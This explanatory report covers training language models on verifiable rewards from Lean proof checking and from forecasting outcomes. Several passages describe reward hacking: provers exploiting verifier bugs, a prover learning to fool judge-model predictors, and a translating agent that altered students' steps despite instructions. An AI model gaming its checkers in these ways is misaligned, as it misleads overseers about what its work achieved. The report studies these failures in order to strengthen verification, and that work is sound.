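The training procedure then subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, only at the tactic's first token. If one of four attempts succeeds, the usual advantage of each failed attempt is about −0.58. If sound tactics in failed proofs score 0.5 and the rest score 0, the sound ones get an extra 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, and the others get −0.25. Training then discourages a sound opening less strongly (−0.33) than the step that broke the proof (−0.83). If all four attempts fail, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but this procedure still rewards the sound tactics.

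Kim and Yun trained two existing provers and saw modest improvements. On the miniF2F test set, with 32 and 64 attempts per problem, success rates rose by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points over the starting models. On ProofNet, a test of undergraduate mathematics, three of the four comparisons improved by 0.8 to 1.4 points and the fourth was flat. Step-level rewards also beat whole-proof rewards alone in most settings.

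The gains may be small partly because Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful. A proof attempt can include dozens of valid steps without getting closer to its goal, and only a finished proof shows that the steps were useful. In principle, a model could earn credit for valid steps that lead nowhere, which would be a mild form of reward hacking even if the checker made no errors.

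### When a model predicts the verdict

Training requires so many checks that even quick ones take a long time in total. In the EPFL experiments, each training step produced 1,024 proofs. Lean took about 420 of the step's 1,050 seconds to check them, while expensive AI chips sat idle. The researchers also stopped any check that ran longer than 60 seconds and gave that proof no reward. When they later reran 870 of these checks with a ten-minute limit, 797 finished, and 58% of those proofs were valid.

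Milikic and colleagues trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof, using 4.84 million programs that Lean had already labelled. One model makes a quick prediction. If it predicts that the proof is valid, a second model rewrites the proof with the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The pair accepts the proof only if the second model predicts no errors. The pair agreed with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs from three public provers, compared with 59% for always predicting rejection. However, it still accepted nearly one in five invalid proofs. Valid proofs were easier to predict, and the researchers suggest this is because proofs fail in many different and often rare ways.

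During training, Lean and the predictors ran at the same time. The predictors finished after about 90 seconds, by which point Lean had settled about 43% of the proofs. The researchers kept those verdicts and used predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by about 31%, to 720 seconds. As a control, they trained a model with Lean alone, limited to 13 seconds per proof, which made the steps equally short. In the final test, Lean checked every proof.

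| Reward during training | Seconds per step | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 1,050 | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean plus predictions | 720 | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 720 | 59.8% | 69.7% |

Using the predictions barely reduced measured ability, and it worked better than giving up on slow checks. However, training the predictors took 740 hours of chip time, and on the researchers' eight chips it would take about 1,000 training steps to save that much. Laboratories that run Lean on far more processors would save less time.

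A prediction loses independence from the model in training, because the predictor is a judge model, though an unusually specialized one, and a proof can fool it. The pair accepted 17.8% of the prover's invalid proofs at step 25, 25.7% at step 125, and 28.9% at step 250. Weaker predictors did much worse. By step 250, the quick yes-or-no model on its own was accepting 74.1% of invalid proofs, and a smaller model was accepting 99.6%, so the smaller model's approval carried almost no information. Zhou found the same pattern when a model graded its own arithmetic, even though arithmetic can be checked exactly.

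Lean limited the damage even though it settled only 43% of cases. If those cases had been a random sample, an invalid proof at step 250 would have had roughly a 16% chance of earning a reward, compared with 29% under the predictors alone. False acceptances had nearly levelled off by the end of the run, but they might rise again in a longer run or with a prover better at finding invalid proofs that the predictors accept.

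A predictor can also save time by choosing which proofs Lean should check first. A bad prediction may cause a valid proof to be missed, but it can't lead to a reward for an invalid one, because Lean still gives the verdict. On ProofNet, where valid proofs are rare, Milikic and colleagues allowed one Lean check per group of attempts at the same problem. Among groups known to contain a valid proof, the check found one 57.2% of the time when the predictors chose the candidate and 47.9% when the choice was random.

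### Reward and audit

The EPFL researchers used Lean to supply rewards during training and to audit the results in the final test. Rewards have to be fast because training needs hundreds of thousands of them. Abandoning a valid proof after 60 seconds is acceptable in training because there will be plenty of others. An audit of a finished proof can take days, but a single false acceptance defeats its purpose.

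An audit also works whether a person or a model wrote the proof, even if the model never trained on Lean. Reservoir, the online registry of Lean packages, offers a tool called Comparator for such audits. The auditor puts the statement in a separate file, lists the axioms the proof may use, and can run a second kernel as a cross-check.

The largest audit so far covers the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians had considered settled for decades. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists all of them, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its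 staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But 34 departures from the published record were more serious, and the worst concerned a component of the proof, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology press, traces it to a 1986 proof by Walter, in which a key claim fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a repair, which required a new theorem. Cureton and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that the kernel checked every logical step of the completed proof, including the route around the flaw.

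The classification therefore still holds, and the audit corrected the argument for it. Human readers tend to correct misprints without noticing and to supply conditions the author forgot, but Lean can do neither, so every gap stops the work until somebody fills it. A team led from Tsinghua University had a similar experience with a smaller part of the same proof. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that their AI-assisted system wrote about 994,000 lines of Lean in seven months, resolving conflicting definitions in two classic texts and correcting long-standing slips.

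On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. A Lean version, which OpenAI used to audit the proof, followed the next day, and the company published both on October 26. Expert review of such an important proof could easily have taken months. However, a check by Lean's kernel shows that a theorem is true without explaining why. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts raw research data, and the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

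Earlier that month OpenAI had released hundreds of machine-written results at once, far too many for specialists to review quickly. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The Xena post notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean version. This is only weak evidence that Lean filters out errors. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers chosen at random would all have lacked it about one time in six, and the post attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error.

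An accepted Lean proof also does not show that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct, because the two may prove the theorem in different ways. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean and written proofs about the equations of fluid flow differ in this way. Authors can still use Lean to check their own work. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the mathematicians formalized part of the main result in about 240,000 lines as an additional check while finishing the manuscript.

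Once a proof checker has accepted a proof, other researchers can build on the theorem without first working through the argument. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several who did so within weeks of OpenAI's October releases. For example, Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended a formalized bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed for matrix multiplication from the complex numbers to every field (any number system with division). Lean also checked their extensions.

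## What an accepted proof leaves unproved

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses, provided the kernel has no error. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that this guarantee covers only one step of a longer process. Before the kernel runs, somebody has to pose a problem in ordinary language and translate it into Lean. The kernel doesn't check that translation, or what people later report that the proof achieved.

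### Statements that miss the intended meaning

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. A careless translation into Lean, with the proof left out, might look like this:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include zero. Since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, the formal statement is false, and a prover could disprove it in a line or two. Adding the assumptions that *a* and *b* are greater than zero fixes it.

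A mistake in the assumptions can also make a theorem far too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an endless sequence of the letters *a* and *b* that repeats every *N* letters and no sooner. In the translation, "no sooner" became the assumption that the sequence never matches itself when shifted by fewer than *N* letters. But that includes a shift of zero letters, which leaves every sequence unchanged, so no sequence can satisfy the assumptions.

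A theorem with contradictory assumptions is called vacuously true, and its proof is trivial because a contradiction implies everything. Suppose that *P* and "not *P*" both hold. Then "*P* or *Q*" holds, because *P* does. But *P* is also false, so *Q* holds, whatever *Q* is. A prover could therefore complete the CombiBench problem without using any fact about repeating sequences, and it could prove the opposite conclusion in the same way. The maintainers of CombiBench have since corrected the problem.

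Lean's conventions cause subtler errors. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One problem in the collection FormalMATH asks for a proof that every number of the form *a*² + 1 also has the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. For example, *a* = 1 gives 2, and so does *b* = 1, because 1 − 4 + 5 = 2. The Lean version used natural numbers, so 1 − 4 became 0 and *b* = 1 gave 5. No other *b* gives 2 either, so the Lean version is false even though the original statement is true.

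### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Beyond Compilation*. They asked language models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Their best older-generation system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could search for definitions, read Lean's error messages and try again. Lean compiled 87.2% of its translations, so these were well-formed statements, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Three human reviewers examined every translation that had compiled but that the judges had rejected, and a majority confirmed errors in the translations of 23.8% of all the statements.

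One of the faulty translations was of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but lacks the identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two judges, still gave this translation 10 out of 10, as did one of the three human reviewers.

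Lean's error messages almost tripled the number of faithful translations GPT-5.2 produced, but they also raised the share of compiling translations that the judges rejected from 17% to 37%. Without any tools, the model produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected nine. With the error messages alone, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. A model that revises a statement until it compiles may end up with one that differs in meaning from the original.

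Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these, but a review by two newer models attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge's own mistakes. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus 5.5 took part in reviewing its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

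Error rates vary with the material. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, the set of competition problems the EPFL researchers used to test their prover. Several corrected versions now circulate, and papers often don't specify which one they used, so their scores can be hard to compare.

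Experts also make mistakes when they translate theorems into formal statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main results of 50 recent papers by hand. They reviewed every translation in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ = 1 because log 1 is zero.

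Translation errors are most troublesome when they hide the mistake that a check should catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). The most common cause was a small slip, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean could not compile the step as written, so the system corrected the slip while trying to make it compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A reward based on such translations could credit a model with reasoning that the translator had repaired.

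### Why the harm depends on the use

A bad translation does less damage when a model is training on formal problems, because Lean's result is still correct for the statement the model received. A model that disproves the careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem is rewarded correctly, so Hubert and colleagues could train AlphaProof on mistranslated problems.

Bad translations still waste effort, especially when training rewards only proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems whose statements were impossible to prove, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. With vacuous statements, training rewards a model for looking for contradictions in the assumptions, which is a legitimate skill but teaches little about the intended subject.

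The harm is much greater when somebody cites the proof as the answer to the original question. In 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its prover, Aristotle, had solved several of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version of problem 480 mistakenly required *m*, instead of *n*, to be nonzero, and Aristotle found a trivial proof that was valid but did not settle Erdős's question. The mathematician John Baez identified this proof as one of three results behind Harmonic's claim.

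Problem 124 had an older fault. According to an account quoted on Hacker News, Erdős left out a key condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem, and without that condition the answer follows from a known result. Nobody noticed until Aristotle proved the easier version within hours. Nguyễn (2025) opened a Lean forum thread about the news, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm the formal statement before anyone got excited.

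One protection is to agree on the statement before anybody has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of formal statements, started at Google DeepMind, in which people with expertise in Lean and in the relevant mathematics review each new entry. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about polynomial maps, a formal proof of the statement already in the collection confirmed the counterexample.

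Provers also help find mistakes in the collection. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the entries, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find mistranslations. If a three-line proof settles a conjecture that has been open for 50 years, the formal statement is probably wrong. More than a third of the entries are tests or basic facts about the definitions, which should be easy to prove if the definitions are right. Browning and colleagues report that the maintainers had merged 511 corrections of mistranslated statements by October 2026. This count doesn't give an error rate, but it indicates how much checking the statements need even after expert review.

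### When the kernel is wrong

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It proved nothing about the conjecture, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a soundness bug, an error that lets the kernel accept proofs of false statements.

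On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Lean's developers submitted a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. In a postmortem quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, attributes the failure to a mistake in the kernel's code, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. Ordinary proofs would not have triggered the bug, because only code that manipulates Lean itself could reach it. But release notes from Lean (2026) warn that such code could also get past the auditing tool Comparator.

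The disproof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for a week by the time Gopinathan reported the one in Lean, so a current copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because the relevant part of its design was copied from that kernel.

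Researchers found more bugs that summer, often with AI assistance. Three days before Kumar's publication, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The August 10 release notes from Lean (2026) list five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz one. Two of the five could affect proofs checked with Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

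A false proof can also get through without a kernel bug if the user agrees to trust more than the kernel. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The proof relied on an optional shortcut that accepts the results of compiled programs as true. For one function, the compiled program disagreed with the logical definition, which was enough to derive a contradiction. Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included the shortcut as an extra entry, so a careful auditor would have caught it, but a reward program that only looked for error messages would have accepted the proof.

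### Why training finds the gaps

In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug outside the kernel could make Lean report no error even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. They conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three cases are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and they don't show that the model learned to exploit the bug during training. It could have triggered the bug by chance while trying an ordinary tactic.

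But training can turn such accidents into habits. In the EPFL experiments, 250 training steps produced 256,000 attempted proofs. If a model triggers a bug by chance once in 100,000 attempts, it should do so two or three times in such a run. If the resulting false proof is the only one accepted in a group of 16 attempts at a problem, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and raises the probability of every step in it. The model is then more likely to trigger the bug again, and each success strengthens the tendency, even if the model doesn't intend to cheat or understand what went wrong.

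The danger that a model will exploit a bug in the proof checker is greatest on problems it cannot solve honestly, because it has no other way to earn a reward there. False statements are the extreme case. If training rewards only proofs, the model can succeed on them only by exploiting a bug. Mistranslating a problem can make it false, so mistranslations do more harm when the checker has a bug. Letting the model disprove statements, as AlphaProof does, gives it an honest way to earn a reward on false ones.

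Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks in the reward itself, including a current version of Lean and an inspection of the axioms each proof uses. They would also ban, or at least restrict, the shortcut that trusts compiled programs. If only the final audit were stricter, it would expose false proofs after the model had already learned to write them.

### Faults outside the proved part

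Proof assistants can also verify software. A proof about a program can be sound, and its statement accurate, without covering the part of the program that fails. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that the new version, lean-zip, worked correctly. In *Lean*, a talk given that March, de Moura (2026) described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

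One of the main theorems proved about lean-zip is that if it compresses any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompresses the result, the original data comes back. This is a strong guarantee against lean-zip corrupting data, but it does not cover a damaged or malicious file that lean-zip never compressed. It also does not require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. Lean-zip has proofs about its compression format, but none about the code that opens archives.

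kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know that the code was verified, and set it to work over a weekend. The agent fed the program unusual and malformed inputs in about 106 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code. It did find two faults:

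- **The archive reader** believed whatever file size an archive declared. A 156-byte file claiming to hold an enormous amount of data made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the code.
- **Lean's runtime**, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, could reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked.

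The runtime fault is the more serious one because it also affected other Lean programs. Still, the result supports the case for verification. Compression libraries have a long history of memory errors, yet the agent, unaware of the proofs, described this code as among the most memory-safe it had analysed. But "proved correct" misleadingly sounds like a claim about the whole program.

The same gap would matter in training, because a model rewarded for programs that satisfy a formal specification would get no reward for handling correctly anything the specification omits. For lean-zip, the omissions concerned ordinary code, which further specifications could cover. Claims about the physical or social world are much harder to specify.

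### How far independent checkers help

Defenders of proof assistants reply that kernel errors are rare, public and quickly repaired, and that using several independent checkers makes them rarer still. The record on repairs is good. The Collatz bug had a fix within an hour of the report. After Trail of Bits' report, Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault in about three hours and fixed the remaining fault within five days. Anybody can run old proofs through a corrected kernel, but there is no comparable procedure for rechecking the past decisions of human referees.

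Kernel bugs are harder to call rare after the summer of 2026, though the burst of discoveries may reflect people and models searching more intensively rather than a worse kernel. Nobody knows how many bugs remain after the repairs. The risk to an ordinary mathematical proof still looks very small, because most of the known bugs required unusual code that a mathematician would have no reason to write.

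Independent checkers help a great deal if their errors are unrelated. If two kernels each accepted one in every 10,000 invalid proofs, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same invalid proof once in 100 million. A June 2026 presentation by Lean (2026) adds that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would have caught alone. This worked for a later bug, described in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*. The official kernel accepted a proof of a contradiction in several versions, including 4.33.0, while kernels that built the relevant part themselves rejected it.

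The Collatz case shows a weakness in the calculation. Lean4lean had inherited the official kernel's bug, so its agreement added little evidence. Nanoda's bug was unrelated, but Kumar built the proof to exploit both bugs at once, and the odds of an accident don't apply to a deliberate search. Reinforcement learning is also a kind of search. If a reward requires two kernels to agree, a model has to find a bug in each before a false proof is rewarded, which is much harder than finding one but not impossible. Fixing a kernel is also less useful in training, because it doesn't undo what the model has already learned from rewards for false proofs.

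Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the statement fails to express what was intended. Every correct kernel would accept the vacuous CombiBench theorem, because its proof is valid. People and judge models have to decide whether a statement has the intended meaning, and both can be wrong or open to persuasion. Formal proof still leaves them much less to check. To trust Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader has to understand a one-line statement and a few basic definitions rather than 13 million lines of code.

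Formal proof saves less checking in much of current research, where the definitions are long. Browning and colleagues examined 207 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* and judged that 30 of them relied on definitions that would take a major research project to write in Lean. Someone would have to check all those definitions before a proof could count as settling the original question.

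## Later events as judges in training

A forecasting question needs much less preparation than a theorem in Lean. It needs a date and a rule, written in advance, for deciding the outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues used questions such as "Will Southampton win on 2025-02-25?" This question did not have to be translated into a formal language, and its answer was public when the match ended.

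### From a question to a reward

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues turned events into rewards in five steps:

1. They chose a cutoff date and froze a collection of English-language news at that date, leaving out articles with missing or ambiguous timestamps.
2. An automated system used the frozen articles to write a yes-or-no question about something that would become clear after the cutoff.
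3. The predictor, which is the model in training, read material from before the cutoff, reasoned about the question and ended with a probability.
4. The resolver, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, settled the outcome from later news. The researchers discarded any question that it could not settle with high confidence.
5. A formula turned the probability and the outcome into a reward.

The predictor answers each question four times, and GRPO compares the four rewards, as it did for the circle problem. If checking how often central banks surprise investors tends to produce better forecasts, the predictor will do it more often.

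### Past events that are new to the model

Many forecasting questions take weeks or months to resolve, and reinforcement learning needs the results of one step before it can take the next. If each step had to wait one day for its outcomes, the 10,400 training steps of DeepSeek's R1-Zero would have taken 28 years.

Researchers avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting. They choose a model whose training text stops at a known date and ask it about events between that date and the present. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training questions from August 2024 to December 2025. The model's knowledge cutoff was earlier, so the outcome was "known to us but not to the model".

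A past event provides a correct answer for training without anyone having to write one. Developers already know the outcome, but it has to be new to the model, so they must keep it out of everything the model reads. Even a single article with the wrong date can reveal it.

Backtesting also limits how often a model can train on a question. In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues presented the questions once, in chronological order. When they repeated questions, the model had in effect learned the outcomes and overfitted badly. New questions are also limited, because they must come from the period after the model's knowledge cutoff. A newly released model may have only a few months of usable history. This is one reason developers generate questions from news articles instead of relying on those people have written for forecasting sites.

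Some researchers may be willing to wait for events to happen as they train a model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites FutureWorld, an April 2026 project that its developers call a live reinforcement learning environment with rewards from real-world outcomes.

### Why honest probabilities score best

A probability can't be right or wrong in the way the answer 33 was right for the circle problem. If a model gives an event a 70% probability and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been the best possible. Rewarding the model for being on the correct side of 50% would avoid this difficulty, but forecasts of 51% and 99% would then get the same reward.

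Proper scoring rules use the whole probability. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, give the standard definition: a score is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and only by reporting them. The two most common strictly proper scores work as follows, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

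- **The Brier score** is (*p* − *y*)², so lower is better. The training reward is its negative.
- **The logarithmic score** is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above 0, and higher is better.

Suppose the true chance of an interest-rate cut is 70%, meaning that cuts follow in 70% of cases with the same evidence. Lower is better for both scores in the table, so the logarithmic score appears with its sign reversed.

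| Stated probability | Brier cost if the bank cuts | Brier cost if it doesn't | Average Brier cost | Average logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** | **0.61** |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Infinite |

The forecaster who says 0.9 does better than the one who says 0.7 whenever the bank cuts, but loses more than that advantage in the other 30% of cases. This works for any true chance *q*, because the average Brier cost is

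*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*), here 0.21, comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

Squaring the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, then for an event with a 70% chance of happening, a prediction of 0.7 would have an average penalty of 0.42, and a prediction of 1.0 would have an average penalty of 0.30. A model trained on that penalty would learn to assign a probability of 1.0 to any event it estimated to be more likely than not.

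The same logic applies when GRPO compares a group of forecasts. Suppose the model gives four answers to the interest-rate question, and each advantage is the negative Brier score minus the group's average. (Forecasting experiments usually skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it can distort the probabilities.)

| Stated probability | Advantage if the bank cuts | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage at a 70% chance |
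|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

If the bank cuts, training on this one question pushes the model toward overconfidence, but training over many similar questions reinforces 0.7 most.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. When an event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.980 for a forecast of 99% and only slightly higher, 0.998, for one of 99.9%. The logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9 for the same forecasts and is infinite for a forecast of 100%. *Future-as-Label* uses the logarithmic score but limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score, possibly because no single outcome can produce a very large penalty.

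Neither score requires a forecaster to have much information. If a model has no information about the central bank, 50% may be the right probability for it to give. Ye and colleagues therefore divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, caused by evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, caused by stating the wrong probability for the evidence it has.

### Three experiments

The best-known experiments come from companies that sell AI forecasting and so had a commercial interest in good results. Lightning Rod Labs ran the first two below, the first with co-authors from Stanford and the London School of Economics, and Mantic ran the third. Lightning Rod has published the training data and the trained model from *Future-as-Label*, so others can check that work.

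In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. The model had already learned to reason from examples written by DeepSeek-R1. In a larger run, they added 100,000 questions written by a language model. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They tested on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

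| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after the larger run, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small model outperformed o1, which was probably 10 to 100 times larger. Training on the 10,000 market questions alone brought the score to 0.199. The rest of the improvement came from the extra questions and from combining seven forecasts, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

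The trained model closed only about 40% of the gap to the market. However, a forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. In a simulation, the researchers bought one share on every test question, choosing "yes" when the model's probability was above the market price and "no" when it was below. The trained model's bets made $52 and o1's made $39. The simulation allowed one cent per share for fees and price movements.

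The reward in the larger run depended partly on outcomes and partly on how an answer read, although outcome training is supposed to avoid judging answers by how they read. Long training on noisy questions tended to produce gibberish or mixtures of Chinese and English, so the researchers deducted points for both. They could also add points for the quality of the explanation.

*Future-as-Label* used the predictor-and-resolver procedure to train Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B. The training set had 5,120 questions with cutoffs from July 2024 to January 2025. Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 500 later questions from the same generator and on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

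| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after outcome training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Combining forecasts does not explain the trained model's performance, because it hardly helped, and neither does model size, because a model seven times larger still did worse. The result on Metaculus also shows that the trained model had not merely adapted to the question generator's style.

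But the untrained model's forecasts were little better than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. The model was also badly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.218 between its probabilities and the actual frequencies, which adds at least 0.047 (the gap's square) to the Brier score. Training cut this gap by about half, to 0.104. Better calibration alone could therefore explain much of the 0.068 improvement on Metaculus, even if the model had become no better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

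Mantic started with a stronger setup. It trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" Before training, research agents investigated each question and wrote a summary for the model. The model could also describe several scenarios, each with its own timing and weight, and a tool calculated a probability from them.

The test used yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters held in the second quarter of 2025. Forecasts were scored on a rescaled logarithmic scale, where answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading general models that Mantic tested. The typical forecast gave about 65% to the actual outcome before training and about 69% after it. A constant forecast of 18.8%,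 the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

This test is less strict than Lightning Rod's in one respect. Mantic's training questions run to December 2025, so some concern events that happened after the test questions resolved. The test questions were not in the training set, but the training questions could have given the model hints about what happened in 2025.

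### Training the search as well

In all three experiments, the model was given its evidence. In two later projects, the model searched for evidence itself, so the reward could also improve how it searched.

Ye and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, provide some confirmation from outside the forecasting companies. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, on 1,028 Polymarket events and had it forecast most of them on several dates before they resolved. On each date, the model could search and read only articles published by then. The same outcome could therefore be used to score both an early forecast made on little evidence and a later one made on more.

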